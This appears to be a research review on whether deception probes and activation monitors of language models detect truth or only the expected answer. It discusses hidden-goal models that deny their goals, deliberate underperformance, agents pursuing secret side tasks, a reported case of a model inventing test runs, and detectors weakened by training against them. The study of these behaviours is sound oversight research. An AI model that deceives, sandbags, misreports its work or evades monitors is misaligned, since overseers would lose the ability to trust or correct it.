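The prescribed answer to a rival is the opposite of the bit, so for that label the conversations with a bit of 0 are the positive ones:

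A_answer = P(S₀ > S₁) + ½P(S₁ = S₀).

When the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, a probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to 1, because each pair of examples with opposite labels counts toward one AUROC or the other, and a tie counts half toward each. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for the truth therefore has an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu confirmed this in 751 combinations of experiment and layer, but the result follows from the labels alone, so the check shows only that the code works.

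The identity affects how to read an AUROC below chance. Two earlier studies of deception probes reported AUROCs of about 0.37. A probe that had found nothing would score about 0.5, so a score far below that means the probe is ranking conversations by something related to the truth, in reverse order. Such a score can't establish that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Jayabahu makes this point without claiming that aliasing caused the earlier results.

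### The game with random letter codes

If the model answered with the digit itself, a probe could just track the digit, so the main version of the game uses a code. For example, the system prompt might state that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival, asks for the flag's value, and tells the model to reply "L" for 0 or "K" for 1. An ally should get "K" and a rival "L". The letters and their meanings change every time, so the letter alone doesn't show which digit the model gave.

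Jayabahu trained several models by reinforcement learning, rewarding true answers to allies and false answers to rivals. Other models only received an instruction to deceive rivals. The probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model answers. The table gives the probes' final-layer AUROC for the true bit in rival conversations.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on both |
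|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, three training runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, constant answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, constant answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The main result, in the first row, is that a probe trained only on ally conversations ranked the rival conversations almost perfectly backwards, but a second probe recovered the true bit from the same activations.

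The second probe can't be the first with its sign reversed, because a reversed probe would be wrong about allies. It also can't be a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the listener's role. The bit is 1 if the answer is 1 and the listener is an ally, or if the answer is 0 and the listener is a rival, and no weighted sum can express that rule. The activations must therefore contain some further information about the bit. However, Jayabahu did not keep the second probe's AUROCs on held-out ally conversations, so the results don't confirm that it works equally well for both listeners.

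The last two rows are the runs that did not invert. These models had learned to give every rival the same answer, which is true for one value of the bit and false for the other. The two values are about equally common, so about half the answers are false. The prescribed answer was still the exact opposite of the bit, so the aliasing was as complete as in the other runs. Although aliasing makes a probe's meaning ambiguous, it does not determine how the probe will behave, and the ally-only probes in these runs mostly followed the truth.

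The contrast hints that the inverted probes follow the answer a model is about to give. In the constant-answer models, that answer contains no information about the bit, so it can't invert the scores. The results can't show whether the probes follow the actual answer or the prescribed one, because the two are identical in a model that always obeys the prescription. Telling them apart would require conversations in which the model makes a mistake, just as telling a species detector from a detector of the model's output requires misclassified birds.

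How often a model lies is also an unreliable guide to whether a probe works. In three training runs of Llama-3.1-8B on a version without codes, the probe's AUROC stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying to rivals more than 90% of the time, then fell to near zero. A developer who tested the probe halfway through training would have seen no sign of this failure.

### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often train a new probe for each prompt or model they want to compare. Jayabahu tested this practice on Llama-3.1-8B with 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Probes refitted to each wording, again on ally conversations only, had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival conversations. A single probe, trained on one wording and then frozen, had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000 on the other 14. The frozen probe's results are evidence against the model's representation of the truth flipping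 under some wordings, which the refitted probes' low scores would otherwise suggest.

For one wording, the refitted and frozen probes were both 100% accurate on held-out ally conversations. When both were tested on the same rival conversations, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Perfect accuracy on truthful cases therefore doesn't distinguish a good truth probe from a reversed one. Differences in how often the model lied don't explain the spread in refitted scores across wordings. Two wordings produced lies in 80.3% and 80.5% of rival conversations, but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

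Freezing a probe is not a general solution. Jayabahu also built a task in which the model has to infer the bit instead of reading it. On this task, probes frozen from the original game scored as low as 0.282 on one model, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Refitting makes it hard to separate changes in the model from changes in the probe, but a frozen probe may not suit the new task. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both.

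### Limits of the game

Training on both listeners gives the probe labelled rival conversations, but it also roughly doubles the number of examples, from 350 to 700. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers of examples, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from separating the two labels. The answers are also only one token long, much shorter than a lie spread over several paragraphs.

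A more serious limit is that the system prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may be reading a copy of the prompt rather than anything the model believes. The inference task addresses this by requiring the model to work out the bit. In one prompt, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B model, a probe trained on both listeners stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This delay is evidence against simple copying. But no model in this task reliably lied to rivals while answering allies correctly, so Jayabahu could not reproduce the main result there.

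A probe can also read information that the model does not use to choose its answer. Jayabahu took the Gemma-2-9B model that always lied to rivals and pushed its activations along the successful probe's direction, but at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In the instructed Gemma model, pushing along the ally-only direction changed the answers more than pushing along the direction that read the truth better. This would make sense if the ally-only direction is closer to the answer itself, but the pushes could also have favoured one answer regardless of the bit.

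The remedy also requires examples of the model lying, each labeled with the truth. An overseer who has not yet caught the model lying may have no such examples.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The same ambiguity is central to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center. They imagine training a "reporter" to answer questions about what another AI system knows. People can supply training answers only for cases they understand, where the true answer is also the one a person would believe, so the reporter may learn to give either. The two differ only when people would be fooled, which is when a reporter would be most useful.

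This problem is harder than Jayabahu's version, because no one can add labelled examples of cases that fool everyone. Changing the form of the reporter doesn't solve it. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) trains a second persona inside the model instead of an external decoder. If that persona's training answers all come from cases people can check, it can fit them in the same two ways.

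One response was to avoid truth labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched for a direction in the activations along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to about one. Truth has this property, but so could any consistent set of opinions, including those attributed to a character in the text.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on 12 datasets each to answer correctly when the prompt named "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it named "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he would call 23 + 14 = 47 true. They then trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They noted that a probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn either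 the correct answer or "what the model will output".

To summarise the results, they calculated how much of the gap between an untruthful and a truthful probe each method recovered:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, the best method still recovered 75%, while the consistency method of Burns and colleagues recovered 54%. With an average floor of 0.53 and ceiling of 0.87, recovering 75% of the gap gives an AUROC of about 0.79, which is useful but leaves many errors.

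These results depend on the layer. Probes on middle layers usually kept following the correct answer in Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers were less predictable. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe achieved at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over chance on the kind of prompts used for training. This rule is more practical than Jayabahu's remedy because it needs no examples of Bob's errors.

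Jayabahu's ally-only probes behaved similarly. In the inverted runs he plotted, they read the true bit perfectly at some earlier layer and reversed only in later layers. But the range of usable layers can be narrow. In one Llama model it was layers 10 to 13 of 32, and finding it required the rival labels.

The later layers of the quirky models still contained the truth. A final-layer probe trained on correct answers in Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862 on hard questions, almost the same as the 0.867 in Alice's. Finding the right direction without those labels was difficult. The fine-tuning also changed the models only slightly, which may have made the truth easier to recover, since Bob's errors could be a late addition to existing knowledge. A model that learned to deceive throughout its training might be different.

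In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of the prompt stating the fact to be recovered. They trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, and the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the training data. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders both helped recover the word, but so did methods that used only the model's text. The experiment therefore shows that hidden knowledge can be recovered, but not that recovering it requires access to the activations.

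### What instructions to lie teach a probe

Many deception probes learn from pairs of instructions, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to lie. The label records which instruction the model received. Jayabahu worked out how often this label matches whether the model actually lied. If the model lies at a rate of d_h under the honest instruction and d_d under the deceptive one, the two agree in a share

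γ = ½[(1 − d_h) + d_d]

of cases where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. For Gemma-2-9B with five pairs of instructions, the rates were 11% and 87%, so γ was 0.88. A fully obedient model has a γ of 1, and then the data can't distinguish "this is a lie" from "the prompt asked for a lie".

In some training sets, researchers write the responses and put the same true statements after both instructions. The model then tells no lies, and the probe can learn only the instruction.

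### Sarcasm, recital and role play

One way to find out what such probes have learned is to keep the situation honest while including features that often accompany lies. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) did this in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*. They tested two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Llama-3.3-70B, one on pairs of instructions and the other on stories in which a character has a reason to lie. None of the new examples involved an attempt to fool the user:

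- In the sarcasm test, the model completed a fact with obvious irony.
- In the "wrong answers only" game, a false answer was what the user had asked for.
- In the recital test, an actor rehearsed a line such as "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week."
- In other tests, the model translated or paraphrased a deceptive line, or spoke as an alien or a medieval peasant.

Both probes flagged 87–100% of the examples of sarcasm, wrong answers and recital as deceptive, but under 36% of the translations, paraphrases and alien responses. They disagreed on the medieval peasant responses, of which the probe trained on stories flagged 96% and the one trained on instructions flagged 4%.

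Not all of these are clearly mistakes. Sarcastic and deliberately wrong answers are false statements, so a probe for falsehood should react to them. These reactions are false alarms only if the probe is supposed to detect an intention to deceive. The rate for the alien may be low because its answers are true, since in the published example it correctly names Russia as the largest country.

The recital results are harder to defend. The recited and translated lines both came from responses in which a character lies, but the probes scored them very differently. Their falsehood can't explain the difference, so the framing or exact wording probably does. The paraphrases also included some neutral commentary, which could have diluted the responses' average scores.

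### Fifteen personas and three competing explanations

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on a larger scale. They collected 8,916 responses from three language models, which answered factual questions either as a helpful assistant or as one of 15 personas that deny basic facts. A flat-earther, for example, had to say whether the Earth is a round globe. The researchers counted a response as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as its default assistant, even if it fitted the persona.

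By that definition, a medieval physician who repeats a medieval error is lying. Gupta and colleagues would call the same response honest, because the falsehood comes from the character's limited knowledge. Whether a probe is right to flag the response as deceptive therefore depends on which study's definition is used.

When each response followed the prompt that produced it, most of the earlier probes had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer in this test followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could tell them apart from the prompt alone. In a second version, the researchers put both true and false answers after the same persona prompt.

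They also built three tests in which the truth goes against another property that a probe might have learned:

- For likelihood, the prompt contains examples in which wrong answers earn points, which makes a wrong answer more probable than a right one.
- For persona belief, the prompt says, for instance, that Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13, but leaves open whether she will say so.
- For compliance, the user asks for an answer in square brackets. The correct answer breaks this rule, as in "(13)" for 7 + 6, and the wrong one follows it, as in "[11]".

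The table gives AUROCs for five of the earlier probes and a new one that von Klinski and colleagues designed.

| What the probe learned from | Own prompt | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
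| Stories with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on instructions scored 0.862 when the prompt revealed the label and 0.438 when it did not, as expected if it had mainly learned to recognise the instruction. The score of the probe trained on pairs with identical prompts barely changed.

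In the compliance test, truth and compliance are exact opposites, so a probe's AUROCs for the two again sum to one. For example, a probe that scores 0.032 for truth scores 0.968 for compliance. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance for truth. The exception scored 0.956 but was below chance on two other tests, so it was not a reliable truth probe either.

Compliance can't be the whole explanation. A true answer also goes against the persona prompt, but two of the probes that did worst on compliance still did well with a shared persona prompt. The clash with an explicit formatting rule may be stronger than the clash with a persona prompt.

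The new probe uses a remedy similar to Jayabahu's. Its training data include questions where the system prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer, so the true answer and the compliant answer differ. The researchers acknowledge that its perfect results on the three special tests are unsurprising, because they designed the training to separate those properties. The persona result is better evidence, since the training data contained no personas. But probes may still confuse other properties. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored only 0.171 with a shared persona prompt.

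### Concept vectors trained without the concept

Probes on image models have the same weakness, except that they read the scenery instead of the expected answer. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied concept activation vectors, the directions that linear probes learn for concepts such as "car" or "horse". For each of 148 concepts, they trained a probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without, using the activations of a ResNet50 network. They then collected 50 images that the probe had wrongly flagged as containing the concept, and trained a second probe to detect those images.

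The second probe was trained without any positive examples of the concept, but it still identified the concept in new images with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first probe and 50% for guessing. It got more than three quarters of the first probe's advantage over chance from things that appear alongside the concept, such as roads and vegetation for cars.

The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, which the researchers take as evidence that ordinary probes rely heavily on such features. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy because they selected the second probe's images for scoring highly on the first probe, so the second probe partly learned to imitate the first. Some images may also have shown close lookalikes, such as a van for a car, in which case it would be reasonable for both probes to use the same features.

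An ordinary concept vector can still contain some of the right information. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that a small step along the "dog" direction raised the network's scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for most other classes. High accuracy is evidence that a probe has found something predictive, but we need further tests to identify what it found. For example, we can test whether a probe detects cars or roads by using images of cars without roads and roads without cars.

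### The same denial, true for one model and false for another

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a probe can detect more than the expected answer. In *Telling FIBS*, they trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. In each conversation, a model's final reply either contradicts something already established or does not.

Most of these conversations end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The first reply can be honest or deceptive, and so can the answer to the follow-up. "Yes" is true after an honest reply and false after a deceptive one, so a probe can't succeed by learning that a particular word means honesty. The researchers also included equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples and controlled for length and number of messages. Where models had produced their own lies, the researchers added replies the model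 had not written, so that a probe couldn't use who wrote a reply as a shortcut.

They then tested the probes on lies that no one could identify from the text. They used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. In one comparison, two of these models denied having a particular goal, but only one of them was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. The expected answer was "no" in both cases, so a probe that detected only that answer would have scored about 0.5.

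For each of the eight models, the researchers compared the model's false denials of its own goal with its true denials of other goals. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two trained to conceal a gender. The lies and the true denials concern different goals, so a probe might react to a topic from the model's fine-tuning without detecting a lie.

One of the models makes it possible to test whether the probe reacts only to the topic. When its system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer hardware towards a fictional company, Bird Labs. For free users it behaves normally. The probe caught 94% of the model's denials of this goal to enterprise customers, at a false-positive rate of 2%. It flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users, which the researchers consider true because the model has no such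 goal in that setting. A probe that reacted only to the topic would have flagged both. However, its AUROC for the free-tier denials was 0.75, so the topic may have had some effect.

The probes also did well on political questions that Chinese models tend to answer falsely under pressure. On every model but the smallest, all the probe designs had an AUROC of at least 0.98. But the truthful answers for each model came from only 2 to 22 questions, which makes it easier for a probe to score well by recognizing the topic.

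This success comes partly from more powerful probes. The strongest design, a small neural network that reads six layers and many tokens, had a median AUROC of 0.94 on seven of the hidden-goal models when the honest examples came from a set of control questions. A "Did you lie?" probe in an earlier study had reached 0.75 on a similar test. Linear probes trained on the new data reached 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer.

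A much simpler measure did about as well as the probe on the hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". The median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The information was often available in the model's output probabilities, even when its stated answer was a denial. The same measure did worse on the political questions, at 0.70 to 0.96 for the Qwen models, so the probes picked up information there that the output probabilities showed less clearly.

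The one weak result, an AUROC of 0.63, came from a model trained to underperform deliberately at mathematics. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has this goal when nothing in the conversation brings it out. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the previous turn contained an example of the behaviour. That fits their explanation, but the example also puts evidence of the goal into the text, so this version no longer tests for knowledge that is found only in the activations. A separate method of interpreting activations also supported their explanation. Without such independent evidence, researchers could use this kind of explanation to excuse any lie that a probe missed.

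## What does an overseer lose when a concept only repeats the output?

An overseer can use a concept reading to check the reasons for an answer, correct the model, or flag a wrong answer. A concept that only repeats the output is a poor tool for all three, even if it looks accurate in a test.

Suppose a classifier mistakes a godwit for a curlew and shows a high score for "curved beak". Someone checking the model's reasons would see this as good support for the answer. But if the score only follows the answer, the model would show the same high score for any bird it called a curlew. The score makes a wrong answer more convincing without adding any evidence from the photograph. The tests on CUB showed that such a score may hardly move when someone blurs the beak.

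To correct a model, the overseer first has to find a wrong score. An output detector's score always fits the answer, so it doesn't help the overseer decide where to look. Entering the right value may not help either. If the feature is a probe, the model never uses its score, so overwriting it does nothing. A concept bottleneck model does use the score, but as evidence of the species, so an overseer who sees no beak and marks "curved beak" as absent may turn a right answer into a wrong one. This could still happen in models that respond strongly to corrections, like Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid models.

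When a concept's reading conflicts with the model's answer, at least one of them is wrong, and someone can take a closer look. A reading that only repeats the answer never conflicts with it, so the overseer loses this warning.

### A worked example with 1,000 answers

Suppose a model judges whether each of 1,000 statements is true and gets 50 wrong. The overseer has a reading named "the statement is true" and flags every answer that conflicts with it.

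If the reading follows the evidence and is right 90% of the time, whether or not the model is right, it conflicts with 45 of the 50 wrong answers. It also conflicts with 95 of the 950 right answers, where the reading is mistaken. The overseer therefore flags 140 answers, of which 45 (32%) are wrong, compared with 5% of all answers.

If the reading copies the model's answer instead, it is right whenever the model is, so its accuracy is 95%. But it flags none of the model's errors. A developer who chose the more accurate of the two readings would therefore pick the less useful one.

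The table adds three variations. The numbers are averages.

| Reading | Accuracy | Answers flagged | Wrong answers caught | Share of flagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | 90% | 140 | 45 | 32% |
| Copies the answer | 95% | 0 | 0 | – |
| Copies the answer, but reverses a random 10% | 86% | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Copies a random half of the answers and follows the evidence for the rest | 92.5% | 70 | 22.5 | 32% |
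| Follows the evidence, but shares all the model's mistakes | 90% | 50 | 0 | 0% |

The third row shows that disagreement alone is not enough, because the answers a noisy copy flags are no more likely to be wrong than the rest. In the last row, the reading makes 100 mistakes, including all 50 of the model's, so every flag is a false alarm. Yet this reading is exactly as accurate as the one in the first row. How useful a reading is as an alarm depends on whether its mistakes overlap with the model's, and its accuracy doesn't show that.

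A copy can also give false reassurance. When the reading in the first row agrees with the model, the chance of an error drops from 5% to 0.6%, because only 5 of the 860 unflagged answers are wrong. An overseer who mistakes a copy for such a reading would also put the chance at 0.6%, when it is still 5%. If they mistook three copies for independent readings, each 90% accurate, they would put it even lower, at about 1 in 14,000, though it would still be 5%.

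In general, if the model is wrong in a share e of cases and an independent reading is right in a share a, the share of flagged answers that are wrong is

ea / [ea + (1 − e)(1 − a)].

How useful the reading is depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. If only 5 answers in 1,000 were wrong, a reading that is right 90% of the time would still catch most of them, but about 96% of its flags would be false alarms. For a very reliable model, an overseer needs either a much more accurate reading or a practical way to check the flagged answers.

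### Why a copy adds nothing

If a reading S is a function of the output O, the output leaves no uncertainty about it, so H(S | O) = 0. For any other quantity Z,

I(S; Z | O) ≤ H(S | O) = 0.

Z could stand for the true concept or for whether the answer is correct. An overseer who already knows the output can't learn anything more about either from the reading. Adding random noise to the copy doesn't change this, as the third row of the table illustrates.

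"Output" here has to mean everything the overseer already sees. A language model calculates a probability for each possible answer, but a user usually sees only the answer. A feature that tracks the model's confidence can therefore give new information to an overseer who reads only the text, but not to one who also has the probabilities.

The argument also applies only once the output exists. Before then, a feature that predicts the output can give early warning. If an AI agent is about to delete a company's files, a reading that only predicts the command is still valuable, because someone can stop the agent. The reading can't show whether deleting the files is a mistake, so the overseer needs another way to judge that.

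A partly leaky score can also help. In the fourth row of the table, the reading catches half as many wrong answers as one that always follows the evidence, but its flags are just as reliable. With a continuous score, the overseer can also compare each value with the usual range for the model's answer. If "curved beak" is normally about 0.97 when the model says "curlew", a score of 0.80 might justify checking the photograph, even though both values mean "present".

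### What activations add to the text

An overseer can often use another language model to read the text, so a probe has to be compared with that option. The evidence so far on whether a probe does better is mixed, and the size of any benefit depends on the task.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two collections of tasks for AI agents. Each agent used software tools to do an ordinary job, and in some runs it also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. The probes and several language-model monitors scored individual steps for signs of the side task. The monitors could read the agent's actions but not its reasoning or system prompt. On SHADE-Arena, the best reported AUROC was 0.987 for the probes and 0.977 for the monitors. On BashArena, it was 0.980 for the probes and 0.976 for the monitors.

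These small differences can become larger at the threshold an overseer would use. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught more of the steps after the side task began than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 did, by 25 to 28 percentage points. The researchers set these thresholds on the test data, so the rates might not hold on new data.

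The probes may also have had an advantage that has little to do with reading the model's intentions, because the agent's activations could reflect instructions in the system prompt, which the text monitors never saw. Detecting those instructions would not be enough by itself, since the steps before the side task began counted as harmless, but it could still help. A fairer comparison would give the monitors the system prompt too. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning might also do better.

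When an overseer can't tell the answer from the text alone, as with the identical denials of hidden goals described earlier, any probe that succeeds adds information that a text monitor lacks. That information may already be in the model's output probabilities, though.

A probe could also succeed only because the model it is attached to reads the text well. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this effect from information found only in the original computation. Their models judged whether the writer of an online post was in the wrong, after the user had hinted at an answer. A monitor then had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

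One monitor read the model's activations on the original conversation. Others read the same model's activations on an altered version, in which the researchers had paraphrased the prompt, put the whole conversation into a single message, or added a system prompt describing it as a replay. The researchers also tried a simple signal from the output, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers. Low confidence in the hinted answer suggests that the hint changed the model's answer. The table gives AUROCs.

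| Signal | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Best altered version | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Difference in log-probabilities | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Asking the model, without training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The original activations gave the best results for every model, and also in a second task with an agent that reviewed code, but they beat the best altered version by at most 0.014. An overseer with only the text could therefore have recovered most of the performance by running that text through the same model again.

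A signal taken from the output can look almost as good as an internal one on average but be much worse where the model's answer is least stable. In some examples, rewording the prompt changed what the model would have answered without the hint. All the signals did worse on these examples, but the difference in log-probabilities did especially badly. Its AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the other examples. The monitor with the original activations did best for every model, often by a larger margin than overall.

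In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly. Across three models of similar size, probes on a model's own activations were generally no better than probes on another model's activations. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe that predicted one model's success would usually be right about another's.

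The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but none on mathematics. The factual result is evidence that the activations contain something specific to the model, but the size of the advantage is harder to interpret because these questions put the probe that uses the other model's activations at a disadvantage. If that probe has partly learned to predict when the other model succeeds, what it learned will push it toward the wrong prediction on every one of these questions.

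These comparisons should also include simpler methods. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that asking the model directly was a reasonable baseline when compute was not a concern, but that probes could do substantially better with enough training data.

An overseer can use a probe and a text monitor together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combined the two to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On about 7,000 attempts to get around a model's safeguards, a probe and a small language-model classifier worked better together than either did alone. Combining two language-model classifiers gave a smaller improvement. The probe's scores were less correlated with the small classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. This is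 a practical example of the difference between the first and last rows of the 1,000-answer table, where the readings are equally accurate but differ in whether they share the model's mistakes.

### How developers use internal readings

The clearest uses in 2026 are misuse alarms. In Cunningham and colleagues' system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe checks every exchange while the model is writing. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language-model classifier examines the exchange, and a weighted combination of the two scores determines whether it is blocked. In a month-long trial on real traffic, which recorded decisions without enforcing them, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The full system would have refused 0.05% of traffic, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe had flagged. False alarms at the first stage are therefore tolerable,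 as long as the second check takes little enough compute.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. This research informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini, which run on the user's prompt before the model writes anything. In a combined version, the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the rest. Sending 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than either alone, although the uncertainty was large.

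A misuse probe could merely detect the model's output. Models refuse most openly harmful requests, so a probe trained on such requests might learn to predict refusals. It would then fail on the requests that matter most, where a user has persuaded the model to comply. Cunningham and colleagues' test makes this less likely for their probe, because it used real attempts to get past the safeguards and counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave a harmful answer and the probe missed it. About 1.4% of attempts succeeded, and it would be hard to keep the rate that low by predicting refusals, unless few of the attempts drew a harmful answer.

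Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a similar two-stage system for cyber misuse. It also describes a use closer to checking reasons, in which another Claude model reviewed transcripts with a tool that turns activations into short descriptions, looking for places where the internal state of the model under review differed from what it wrote.

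In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a game and reported that the new version had won its test runs. A text monitor could have caught the false report, because the model had no tools for running code in that session, but the descriptions add evidence that the model invented the runs rather than made a mistake. In other cases, the descriptions suggested that the model had settled on a harmful action before it began to reason about whether to take it. Even a reading that only predicts the output can then reveal that the written reasoning may not have determined the decision, which the output alone doesn't show.

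The reviewers mostly studied transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, so the results don't show how many problems the descriptions would reveal without that monitoring. Oldfield and colleagues also list hallucination as a known weakness of tools that describe activations in words.

*Section 4b*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that an automated system used sparse autoencoder features to flag samples of training transcripts. The features were named for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). As with the misuse probes, a feature used this way needs to pick out transcripts worth reading, and the accuracy of its name matters less if someone then reads them. An overseer who took the same feature as proof of deception would need much stronger evidence that the name was accurate.

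### Tests to ask for before relying on a named feature

The right tests depend on the use. For an alarm, the most important ones cover the model's mistakes, the comparison with text and the conditions of deployment. Someone who wants to check reasons or make corrections also needs to know what drives the score and how the model uses it. An overseer should ask the developer to do the following:

- Compare the feature's scores among inputs that got the same answer, using a separate concept label for each input. If the scores are no better than chance at identifying the concept there, the feature is an output detector.
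- Report results on the model's wrong answers separately. This shows whether the feature follows the truth or the model's answer. The test needs plenty of mistakes, because even 45 catches out of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 79% to 96%.
- Hide or change the evidence for the concept, and compare the effect with changing something irrelevant. A score that responds equally to both is not grounded.
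- Include cases where the concept and the expected answer conflict, such as false answers that the prompt asks for. This detects aliasing in the probe's training data.
- Replace each concept score with the model's own yes-or-no value. If accuracy drops, the answer depends on extra information in the scores or on something outside them.
- Replace any unnamed inputs to the label predictor with values that don't depend on the example. The share of answers that change shows how much the model relies on a side channel.
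- Retrain the model with random or irrelevant concepts. If accuracy stays high, the concept layer may be redundant, and good performance is no evidence that the names fit.
- Correct a few concepts at a time, with values that a person can see in the input. This detects corrections that make the answer worse, which a test with class-level labels or a complete set of corrections can miss.
- Compare the feature with a monitor that reads the same text and with the model's output probabilities, including on cases where these signals disagree. This shows whether the feature adds anything to what the overseer could already have.
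- Test the feature on data like those it will meet in use, with the threshold fixed in advance. This detects features that work only under the conditions of their training. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a simple linear probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in very long ones.
- Repeat the tests after any further training of the model. Training a model against a detector can make the detector less informative, although *The Obfuscation Atlas* also reports conditions under which such training reliably produced honest models.
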